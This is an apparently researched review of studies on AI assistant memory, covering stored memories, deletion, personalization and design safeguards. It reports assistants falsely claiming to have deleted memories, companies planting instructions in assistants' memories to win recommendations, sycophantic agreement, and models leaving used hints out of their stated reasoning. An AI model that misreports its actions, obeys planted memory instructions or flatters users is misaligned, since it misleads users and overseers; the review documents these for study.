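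Whether people want answers based on their memories depends a good deal on which model writes them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with some of the person's memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7 per cent of the time and the answer without them 41.9 per cent, and rated the two about equal the rest of the time. They preferred the answers with memories when the model was Claude Opus 5 (48.1 to 36.5 per cent) or GPT-5.2 (44.1 to 34.9), but strongly preferred the answers without them when it was Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5 to 30.7).

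People liked personalization less when the models were told to bring in personal context wherever possible. They favored the answer that used memories in only 34.6 per cent of choices and the answer without them in 49.3 per cent. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the choice would matter less for most everyday questions. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and favored the same answer only 68 per cent of the time.

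Automated judges chose the personalized answers much more often than the users did. Developers who use such judges to train or test their assistants could therefore add personal details that people don't want. Asking users would help, but it would not solve sycophancy. People can tell when an assistant brings up their hobbies for no reason, and they dislike it, but they are much worse at noticing when it agrees with them too readily, and they tend to enjoy that.

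Results for newer models suggest that memory does not have to make an assistant sycophantic or intrusive. GPT-5.1 became no more sycophantic with a memory profile, and GPT-5.2 rarely used irrelevant memories, even in cases designed to make it do so. But GPT-5.2 did badly on moral questions with Mem0's memories, so a good model does not make up for a memory that has lost half the conversation. GPT-5.2 also failed to use a helpful memory in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, though Claude used irrelevant memories more often.

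### Asking instead of assuming

When an assistant isn't sure whether a memory still applies, it can ask. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 25 models do this and five other things that help people direct their own lives. Each model answered 500 invented requests for each behavior, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 per cent.

Of the six behaviours, models scored lowest on asking a clarifying question when a request lacked crucial information, averaging 24.2 per cent. They averaged 33.0 per cent for declining to act as a friend, partner or professional adviser, and 33.5 per cent for helping people learn instead of giving them the answer. They scored 39.2 per cent for leaving important decisions to the user, 39.6 per cent for correcting a false statement the user made in passing, and 42.1 per cent for respecting unusual values instead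 of steering people towards conventional ones. When simulated users asked a model to make a major decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, it typically expressed some hesitation before recommending what to do.

Anthropic's models had the highest overall scores and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user (59.5 per cent, against 17.8 per cent for xAI's), but they were the worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models improved on some measures but not others. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus asked clarifying questions far more often than most earlier models, scoring between 62 and 81 per cent. But Anthropic's scores for keeping social boundaries fell from around 90 per cent with Claude 3.5 to between 12 and 24 per cent with the Claude 4 models.

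Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores as a ranking, because people reasonably disagree about what supports agency. An experienced user, for example, may prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question. The tests also covered only single messages to models without memory. An assistant with memory could ask fewer clarifying questions because it already has some of the answers stored. This saves time when the user wants a vegetarian recipe. But when someone asks for help planning the next five years, asking "Do you still want to leave your job?" lets them say if they have changed their mind.

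## Audits and user studies of memory assistants in use

Companies don't give outsiders access to their memory systems, but some researchers have studied the products anyway. One team asked users to request their data and donate it, and another opened accounts for invented people and checked what the assistants kept. Both methods give good evidence about what assistants store, but much less about which memories affect a given answer.

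### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users. The users requested their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them, and donated it to the researchers. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly three quarters were men.

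Whenever ChatGPT saved a memory, its memory tool left a record in the chat log. The researchers searched for these records and matched each one to the text of the memory and the message the user had just sent. The memories came from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the 80 people. In those conversations, ChatGPT saved about one memory for every 11 user messages.

Only 84 of the memories, or 4 per cent, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT initiated the other 96 per cent. They detected requests by looking for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed a request such as "keep in mind that I'm allergic to nuts". They may also have missed requests that weren't in English, because 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in another language. But even if they missed three requests for every one they found, ChatGPT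 would have initiated more than four in five memories. OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the memories by content, and it classified 52 per cent as containing psychological information, meaning something about what the user wants, feels, believes or intends. A preference for short answers could count, as could a fear of failure in major career decisions. Desires, which include everyday preferences and goals, were by far the largest group, so the information was often less intrusive than the label suggests. They appeared in 73 per cent of the psychological memories, while emotions appeared in only 14 per cent. Dash and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT favored lasting facts about a person over passing moods. If so, it would often not record a bad day at work, though it could also record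 that day as a lasting wish to leave the job.

GPT-4o also labelled 28 per cent of the memories as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7 per cent as containing especially sensitive kinds, most often health data. More than half of the participants had at least one memory containing sensitive data, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such information unless the user asks. These percentages are rough, since people who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels about 74 per cent of the time. The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, so a lawyer might well count nearly all of the 2,050 memories as personal data.

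### How accurate the memories were

Dash and colleagues describe 84 per cent of the memories as grounded in what the user had said, but they measured the average share of words in a memory that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. That history included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written, so one of its inferences could count as support for the next. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47 per cent. Word overlap is also a weak test of meaning, since "User wants to leave their job" and "User does not want to leave their job" share most of their words.

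A better measure came from asking GPT-4o to read each memory alongside the user's history and rate how well the history supported it. It rated 77 per cent of the memories as things users had said outright or in other words, 14 per cent as following logically from the history, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved the memory that the user likes Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some of the memories rated unsupported were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. The average person in the study had about 32 memories, so at these rates about three of them had weak support or none.

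ChatGPT's memories were therefore mostly faithful to something the user had said, but these ratings don't measure what ChatGPT left out. GPT-4o could reasonably accept "User is unhappy at work" as a paraphrase even if the user had also said they would miss the team. The researchers did not study which memories ChatGPT later used.

The study's data predate the June 2026 redesign. They also leave out the summary of past conversations, described by the programmer Simon Willison, that the older system added to every new chat. Summarizing many conversations takes more interpretation than writing a one-line memory, so errors may be more common in these summaries than in the memories the study covered.

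### Memories that users cannot see

Users can correct a stored memory only if they can find it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how much of an assistant's memory its user can see. They invented two people with about 83 personal facts each, from diet to immigration status, and chose unusual details that an assistant could hardly guess. In June and July 2026, they opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion app Replika. They revealed the facts in ordinary requests for help, without asking the assistant to remember anything. They then deleted the chats but not the saved memory, and looked for the facts in three ways. The table shows the percentage of facts they found with each method.

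| Assistant | On the memory page | Asking "What do you remember about me?" | Asking about each fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 |

On average, the memory page showed 21 percentage points fewer of the facts than direct questions did. ChatGPT's page showed two fifths of the facts, but ChatGPT could produce more than two thirds when asked directly. Gemini and Copilot displayed none but could still produce about a third. Claude's page showed as many facts as direct questions did.

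Few users would ask 83 separate questions, and asking each one once might not reveal everything the assistant has stored. The table counts a fact if the assistant gave it at least once, but ChatGPT gave the correct fact in only 35 per cent of its answers to these questions. An assistant may therefore have a fact stored even when it tells the user it doesn't know it.

Jarin and colleagues knew exactly what they had told each assistant, but they could see only its answers and its memory page. They therefore can't say where the assistants kept the hidden facts or whether those facts would have affected ordinary advice. Their invented users also revealed dozens of private details in about 13 conversations, so they are a poor guide to how much an assistant stores about a typical person.

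### Whether deletion works

The researchers then deleted both the chats and the saved memory, waited 48 hours and asked about each fact again. The share of answers giving the correct fact fell from about 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent for Gemini and Claude, but only from 35.0 to 26.7 per cent for ChatGPT and from 24.8 to 23.8 per cent for Copilot. Replika still gave the correct fact in 13.4 per cent of its answers. ChatGPT could still produce details such as a bowel disease and an experience of harassment. Gemini produced none of the facts after the deletion in this test but disclosed some in other tests, so deletion was not fully reliable for any of the five. Companies acknowledge that a deletion takes time to spread through their systems, so a test a month later might have found less.

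Deletion is difficult partly because an assistant may hold the same fact in several forms. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that a fact can survive in the assistant's earlier replies after the user deletes the message that contained it. According to the paper, summaries may hold copies too.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, had found a similar problem a year earlier. Bogen reports in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that assistants sometimes claimed to have removed a memory but, when the group's testers pressed them, revealed that they still had it and were only avoiding mentioning it. The tests took place in July 2025, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). Bogen gives no procedure or counts, and one reader commented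 that they had tried and failed to get the same result from ChatGPT. The tests are weak evidence by themselves, but the findings of Jarin and colleagues make them more believable.

Bogen also mentions that Grok, xAI's assistant, had a standing instruction never to confirm that it had changed or forgotten a memory. This is unhelpful, but it may do less harm than a false confirmation, because someone who believes an assistant has dropped a wrong inference has no reason to look for its influence in later answers.

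### Companions that store their own conclusions

For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code and instructions of 12 open-source projects without running them, mainly to compare four AI companions with four assistants for practical tasks. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions.

The companions and assistants used much the same memory mechanisms, but the companions more often stored the model's own conclusions about the user. An assistant called GAIA accepts only the user's statements as evidence, so that its own guesses aren't later treated as facts. The companion Miru saves impressions that the model forms during conversation. Its instructions suggest that a long silence from the user may mean coldness, and its records of the relationship include how the user responded to earlier messages. If a user turned down Miru's messages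 during a week in hospital, Miru might record the user as distant. Feng and colleagues found no code that would show the user such a note.

Ombre Brain, a memory component for AI assistants, lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. This resembles human forgetting, but a formula determines what fades. For example, a user's account of a quarrel with their partner might outlast their account of the quiet evening when they made up.

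Some projects didn't fit the pattern. The companion N.E.K.O, for example, records the user's corrections, and one of the assistants stores facts about health and relationships. Code shows what developers designed a system to do, but not how often the system does it. The study left out commercial products, whose code is not public, but Muse's instructions to infer unstated goals suggest that the practice extends beyond hobby projects.

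### Planted memories and advertising

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant instructions in the memories of people's AI assistants to treat the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, all of them legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

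Microsoft counted companies' attempts to plant instructions in assistants' memories but did not measure their effect on users. It does not report how many assistants saved the instructions or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Its most alarming example, in which a finance chief spends millions on a supplier recommended because of a planted memory, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software, and it says some of the attempts no longer work on its own assistant. Still, a successful attempt would be hard for a user to notice, because the assistant would treat the planted instruction as the user's own preference.

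The companies that make assistants also have commercial motives. OpenAI's advertising trial was earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year within six weeks of its launch, CJR reports. In October 2025, the US privacy group EPIC (2025) co-signed a letter about Meta's use of chatbot conversations for advertising, though Meta later said it keeps Muse's data out of its advertising systems. Advertising gives a company a reason to learn what users want and to remind them of it when they are likely to buy. For example, a note that someone dislikes their kitchen is more useful to an advertiser than a note that they decided last year to leave it as it is.

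Memory can also be profitable without advertising. Bogen argues that language models are similar enough for people to switch easily between them, and that stored memories give people a reason to stay. Google's tool for moving memories into Gemini weakens that reason, at least for people moving to Google. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, expect companies to seek increasingly sensitive information as they further personalize their products.

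These motives are a good reason to look for bias, but none of these sources shows that a company has ranked users' memories to suit advertisers or to keep people talking. CJR wrote in April 2026 that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news and news sources that chatbots present.

### What users think their assistants remember

Some users don't know that their assistant has a lasting memory. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group believed a chatbot remembers things only within a single conversation. Some of them opened a new chat to start fresh, which may not work if the chatbot carries memories over. Others thought of memory as an extension of the model's training data, and many admitted they didn't understand it. Interviews can't show how common each belief is, and more people may know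 about memory now that companies advertise it.

People are often surprised by what an assistant has kept. *What should AI forget?* (2026), which summarizes earlier research, reports that users find AI memory too detailed and become uncomfortable when an inference seems wrong or misrepresents them. It also cites a study in which people thought better of a chatbot if they could see its memory and worse of it if they couldn't.

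Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's search engine Bing, said that the company first planned to let people see and edit the profiles that Bing's memory feature wrote about them (quoted in Willison, 2025). But people took offense at descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the company hid the profiles. This spared users' feelings, but they could no longer dispute what a profile said about them.

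It is less clear how many people check what an assistant has stored. Feng and colleagues cite research showing that smart speaker owners made little use of their devices' recording histories. Checking a memory page is a similar chore, so most people probably do it rarely.

People's reactions to unrequested reminders depend a good deal on what they are reminded of. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) notes that it can be unsettling when a chatbot brings up an old conversation. But it also describes an OpenAI employee who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. ChatGPT recommended one more than a nurse had, based on lab results the employee had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed had once mentioned her regret about a school she never attended. Her companion later looked up the school's website without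 being asked, and she was moved that it had returned to something she had put aside, though another person might have found the same reminder painful.

People also want different things from a chatbot's memory. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), one user of an emotional-support chatbot wanted it to preserve everything, including the hard times. Another wanted to block certain memories for a while and bring them back later, since people aren't always ready to face them.

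Research on old photos and posts had already found this mixture of reactions. In 2010, Tejaswi Peesapati and colleagues described Pensieve, a service that emailed people their own past social media content or general questions about their lives. Over five months, its 91 users tended to value the unexpected prompts, though they had signed up for them. In 2019, Anthony Pinter and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had come across upsetting content about former partners on social media. Some of it came from features that resurface old posts. Unfriending a former partner did not always stop the upsetting content, because mutual friends still posted about that person.

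These people at least knew what had upset them, so studies of unwanted reminders can't show how people feel about silent surfacing.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Anthropic searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude harms people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to live by their values.

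Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them a false idea of how well they would suit other work, or lead them to put pay or titles ahead of the creative work they care about. Or it might write a cover letter that misrepresents their motives, which they then send.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to cause this harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user saying "you've opened my eyes" or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The table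 gives both rates as a share of all conversations.

| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so its figure for actions is slightly higher than the one for severe potential. Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual harm a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But the researchers had only the transcripts, and a model could mistake a true belief about a manipulative partner for a false one.

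These harms are rare as a share of all conversations, many of which are about software. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent had at least moderate potential for harm. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and users usually sought that agreement. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

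The study does not show whether memory makes any of this better or worse, because the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time and did not compare people who used memory with people who didn't. They would also have had trouble detecting a lopsided selection of true memories, because a transcript doesn't show what the assistant left out.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had gone on to act against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

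## Rules and designs that leave the choice with the user

If people can rate a conversation highly after picking up a false belief in it, a company can't rely on users to complain when its assistant steers them. Some protection has to come from rules about what an assistant may do, and some from designs that let users see and change what it brings back to them. Company documents and European law already contain such rules, though their drafters mostly had persuasion and news feeds in mind. The designs fit memory better, but few have been tested, and most of those tests were on other products.

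### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on preserving people's epistemic autonomy that includes a rule of thumb for spotting manipulation. It is a red flag if Claude is trying to influence someone "in ways that Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or expects that the person would be upset to find out. An assistant that brought up old worries because worried people keep chatting would fail this test. But the rule concerns influence that Claude is attempting. If retrieval software passes it four notes out of ten, Claude may not know that the other six exist, so it could explain its reasons fully without revealing that the selection was lopsided.

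Anthropic compares relying on an AI with relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people reasonably do without checking everything. It accepts such dependence if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. Users of a memory assistant would therefore need some way to find out when its selections are poor, and they can't tell this from the answers alone.

The equivalent document at OpenAI is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 version forbids the company's models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. Its examples of steering include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The rule isn't among the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so it probably still stands, though both updates also included small edits that the notes don't describe.

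The Spec's rule on "selective emphasis or omission" describes well how curation misleads people, but it applies only if the assistant has an agenda. An assistant that shows three complaints because they rank highest has none. The Spec also has a rule against lying by omission, which covers only information that the model withholds deliberately.

Much of the Spec consists of defaults. The weakest, called guidelines, can change without the user saying anything, because the model may infer from the user's history that they want something different. Balanced treatment of controversial questions is a stronger default, which changes only when a user or developer explicitly asks. OpenAI also says that personalization in its own products should never override anything stronger than a guideline, so ChatGPT shouldn't slant an explanation of tax policy because it remembers how the user votes. Jain and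 colleagues found an older OpenAI model doing something close to this when it could guess a student's politics, so outsiders can at least test whether OpenAI keeps this promise.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through its own hidden instructions, and to optimize answers for the user's benefit instead of revenue. All of these promises are voluntary. To confirm a suspected breach, a user would usually need to know what the assistant had left out.

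### How far European law reaches

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when all of the following conditions hold. The techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

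The ban does not exempt private conversations, so it applies to memory assistants. Because it covers effects as well as aims, a company could break it without intending harm. Most curation would still fall outside it. Suppose an assistant ranks notes by recency and shows mostly complaints, and the user resigns and regrets it. The ranking may have changed the decision and caused harm, but sorting by date is hardly a manipulative technique. The ban would be much more likely to cover an assistant that learned when a user gives in most easily and nudged them then. Because the ban concerns behavior and not belief, it would not protect someone who merely came to believe, wrongly, that they had been unhappy for three years.

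The Act also does little to help users investigate. In the position paper *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) notes that the Act covers transparency and accountability but not memory audits that users could carry out themselves.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one ranking option that doesn't rely on profiling. Users of a memory assistant might want the same rights, but the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public, which an assistant that shows people their own notes in a private chat does not do. ChatGPT's search feature is a harder case because OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold for a very large search engine.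 But the rules for search engines would govern how it ranks web pages and would not clearly cover how ChatGPT ranks memories.

The GDPR helps more because it lets people request a copy of their data, including inferences about them, and demand corrections. In effect, people can see all the data an assistant holds about them but can't choose which of it the assistant uses when they ask for advice.

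### Two proposals for rebalancing memory

Dorri and Zwick (2025) want to go further than the law does. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, they argue that the imbalance in memory between people and AI assistants is a problem even when the company behaves well. Two people dealing with each other both forget, which limits how far either can use the past against the other and makes it easier to forgive and to change, but an assistant can keep nearly everything. In one of their examples, an AI financial adviser reminds a user that last year they regretted their impulsive January purchases. The reminder may be useful, but it makes the assistant the authority on what happened between them. In another, a customer disputes a refused loan, and the company cites archived conversations that the customer has no comparable record of.

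Dorri and Zwick propose six principles. Memory should serve the user's goals, be open to inspection and challenge, fade over time, support the user's own memory instead of replacing it, stay within the part of life it came from, and be subject to outside audits. They attach a prediction to each principle, such as that built-in forgetting will reduce feelings of vulnerability and regret, but they tested none of them. At least one principle could make a decision worse. If the assistant kept work and health strictly apart, someone wondering whether to leave a job might never see a note linking their migraines to their night shifts.

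Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes giving each person a single store of memories, separate from any assistant. Every assistant would have to query it through software that checks permissions, returns only what the task requires, and logs each access. In one example, a family moves to a new state and lets a clinic see their son's vaccination record but nothing else. The report covers a March workshop that HAI, Stanford's AI institute, held with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon Web Services.

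Earlier personal data stores never caught on because running one's own storage was a chore, few other services worked with it, and adding data by hand, as some systems required, was too much work. The workshop's participants think language models make the idea more practical, because people can now state permissions and corrections in ordinary words. This is plausible, but their report gives no test results. The software that decides what a task requires would also be ranking memories. Someone still has to write the rule for curating them, although the proposal gives the user more control over who does the curating.

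### Asking before storing

An assistant could give users a say from the start by proposing each memory and saving it only if they agree. This would stop records from building up unseen and let people reject wrong inferences. Dorri and Zwick suggest the wording "Should I keep this interaction to personalize future suggestions?" Brcic wants the law to require such opt-in defaults. Google came fairly close to this design in late 2024, when Gemini's "Saved info" page held what users had typed there or told Gemini to remember. Most assistants now save memories automatically.

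Cookie notices suggest how people might respond if assistants asked before storing memories. In an experiment published in 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notice on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. They concluded that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively accept third-party cookies if the boxes started unticked. People would surely agree to memory more often, because they benefit from it. But the result suggests that what an assistant stores would depend mostly on the company's default.

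### Showing where a memory came from

Provenance labels address confusion about who said what. Each memory would carry a date, a source and a label showing whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. "You wrote on 4 March that you were fed up" and "Inferred from three chats in March: dislikes job" deserve different amounts of trust. Stanford HAI also wants each entry to record how confident the system is and how the entry has changed. Its sample profile of a student called Alice shows high confidence about the mathematics she has mastered but only medium confidence about the kinds of mistakes she makes. This is partly meant to keep the system from treating passing behavior as a fixed identity. Marchal and colleagues include provenance systems among the conditions for trusting AI with knowledge.

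A memory entry may come from someone other than the user. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask what happens if a colleague or a spouse adds an entry such as "Jonathan prefers short replies to emails" without Jonathan's knowledge. A label showing the source of each entry would let him find out.

The clearest product example is Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It saves memories automatically, but according to Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025), users always see which memory is being used, with a link to its source. The company calls these links "clickable receipts". OpenAI has done something similar with Computer History, a ChatGPT feature that records what people do on their computers. The technology site MacStories found in August 2026 that users can open each memory as a text file or delete it. But the file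 contains an AI-written summary of the activity, so users who read it are checking a description of the events rather than the events themselves.

Links help only if people open them. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a source link in Google's AI summaries on only 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. People may care more about a claim about their own marriage, but probably not about most of the memories behind a restaurant recommendation. A label they can read without clicking seems more useful than a link.

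### Saying why a memory appeared

Even when a memory is well labeled, the user may not know why it came up now. An assistant can explain this in its answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore, and ChatGPT first lists what it is taking into account, such as the July heat and the user's interest in wildlife photography. It then recommends restaurants that take reservations "because you dislike cramped solo seating". Because ChatGPT states the specific preference it is using, a user who no longer minds such seating can correct it.

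The explanation may not be true. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time on average. Newer models may do better. A company could also avoid much of the problem by generating the explanation from a log of what the software retrieved, instead of asking the model what influenced it. But even an accurate log shows only which memories the model received, not how much each one affected its response.

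Even when an assistant explains well why it raised one memory, the user learns nothing about the others it could have raised. If it says it brought up last week's meeting "because you asked about your job," the user still doesn't know that it had a more carefully considered note from last winter.

### Letting users set the selection rule

People can correct for a selection more easily if they chose the rule behind it. On ChatGPT's memory summary page, they can give instructions on which topics to bring up and when, such as OpenAI's example, "don't bring up Stan again". Gemini gained a memory summary in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini’s new Memory summary shows what it remembers about you* reports that users can see what Gemini remembers and either let it keep learning or stop it. When Jarin and colleagues tested Gemini that summer, its memory page showed none of the facts they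 had revealed. The summary is therefore a clear improvement, although it could still leave things out.

Both pages describe more user control over what memory contains than over how it is ranked. For example, a user can exclude Stan, but neither company offers a setting to choose between the newest notes and a random selection.

The assistant also has to follow the instruction. OpenAI's test of whether ChatGPT follows preferences includes instructions of this kind, and the 2026 system failed more than a quarter of the time, according to scores reported by Windows Report. Controls on feeds have also worked poorly. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation studied YouTube's controls with about 22,700 volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Dislike" prevented only 12 per cent. People who find that a control does little may reasonably stop using it.

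### Surfacing only on request

Under a stricter rule, an assistant would bring back a memory only when the user asks, so that a company could not choose the topic or the moment. Claude worked roughly this way when Anthropic introduced search of past chats in August 2025, though Anthropic soon added automatic memory.

Memoro, an earlier wearable prototype that Wazeer Zulfikar, Samantha Chan and Pattie Maes presented in 2024, recorded conversations and gave its user brief spoken reminders on request. In one mode, the user asked a question aloud. In the other, the user only signalled a need for help, and a language model inferred from the conversation what they were trying to remember, so the user controlled only the timing of the reminder. In a study with 20 people, Memoro reduced the time they spent using the device and made them more confident in what they recalled, without making the conversation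 worse. The study didn't examine whether the reminders changed anyone's opinions.

People don't ask for notes they have forgotten, so an assistant that always waits for a request will never bring those notes up. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant raise errands unprompted but wait for a request before bringing up the user's old opinions, feelings and doubts. A user can easily judge a reminder about a missed bill when it arrives, but an unrequested reminder of an old grievance may affect how they feel about someone before they have decided to think about the grievance.

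### Showing contrary or neglected notes

An assistant could also look for notes that its usual ranking leaves out, which is the most direct way to correct a lopsided selection. When a user is leaning one way, it might bring back notes that point the other way, or notes it hasn't shown for a long time. Dorri and Zwick give the example "You initially disliked this product but later reordered it twice". Le Chat's Memory Insights feature also points out trends and "moments worth revisiting" unprompted, though Mistral AI doesn't claim that it looks for contrary ones. Brcic says an assistant gave him an analysis of his own blind spots that he found both informative and perplexing. This is one person's experience, and the analysis may have been no more than plausible criticism.

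There is good experimental evidence that considering the other side helps people judge mixed evidence more fairly. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students mixed evidence about the death penalty. Students usually become more convinced of what they already believed after reading such evidence. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite.

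But if the results from the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used apply here, a fair sample of the notes would help more than opposing notes alone.

### Asking the user to recall first

Before showing its notes, an assistant can ask what the user remembers. This gives the user something to compare with the notes and keeps them from relying entirely on the notes. In a small example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks whether to end a relationship, and the recommended answer leaves the decision to them and suggests that they "think back to when things started to change".

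Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a similar idea with 199 people in 2021. Participants made decisions about meals with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In some versions, they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, ask to see it, or wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often in these versions than when they were simply shown the recommendation with an explanation. They liked the most effective versions least, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The AI's advice was not about anyone's past, so the experiment is better evidence for delaying the recommendation than for asking any particular question.

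Recalling one memory can make related ones harder to recall, so after a user tries to remember something, the assistant should show them the relevant notes.

### Letting memories expire

Letting memories expire keeps an assistant from treating people according to an old mood or who they used to be. It could delete them after a fixed time or give them steadily less weight. Dorri and Zwick also suggest adding an "amnesty" button that erases a chosen period and asking for fresh consent before any risky use of old data. In 2020, Google made automatic deletion after 18 months the default for new accounts' web and app activity. ChatGPT mostly updates its memories instead.

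Research on Facebook posts suggests that a single expiry date would suit few people. In 2013, Lujo Bauer and colleagues followed 63 users for a month and asked another 234 about posts from the past week and from a year earlier. Participants generally did not want posts to fade with age. They wanted a few to become more private and others more visible, and they were poor at predicting which. The study dealt with who may see old posts rather than whether an assistant should use them, but people may be just as bad at predicting which of today's notes they will want in three years.

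Forgetting can also be dangerous. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an assistant to forget their peanut allergy to protect their privacy, forgets the request, and months later lets the assistant order lunch. An assistant should remember allergies for longer than it remembers complaints about a manager.

### Memory-free sessions

A session without memory lets users check whether a memory has silently shaped an answer. ChatGPT offers temporary chats, and Le Chat offers incognito ones. Someone deciding whether to accept a raise could ask the question once with memory and once without, then compare the answers. The difference can be large, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

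An incognito chat needs a clear label. Yuxi Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that 56 per cent of 460 people believed a browser's private mode would keep Google from saving their searches even while they were logged in. Users of an assistant could similarly assume that an incognito chat erases its stored memories, when it only stops the assistant from using them for a while. An answer given without memory isn't neutral either, since it still reflects the model's biases and can't take into account the user's circumstances.

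### Taking memories elsewhere

Export lets a user switch assistants without starting again. Frazier and Joseph compare switching without it to changing jobs and leaving behind an executive assistant who has known you for years. Brcic thinks an assistant's value grows faster than the depth of its memory, so that leaving it eventually feels like losing part of one's mind. He has not measured this, but suggests that researchers could time how long people take to become equally productive with a new assistant.

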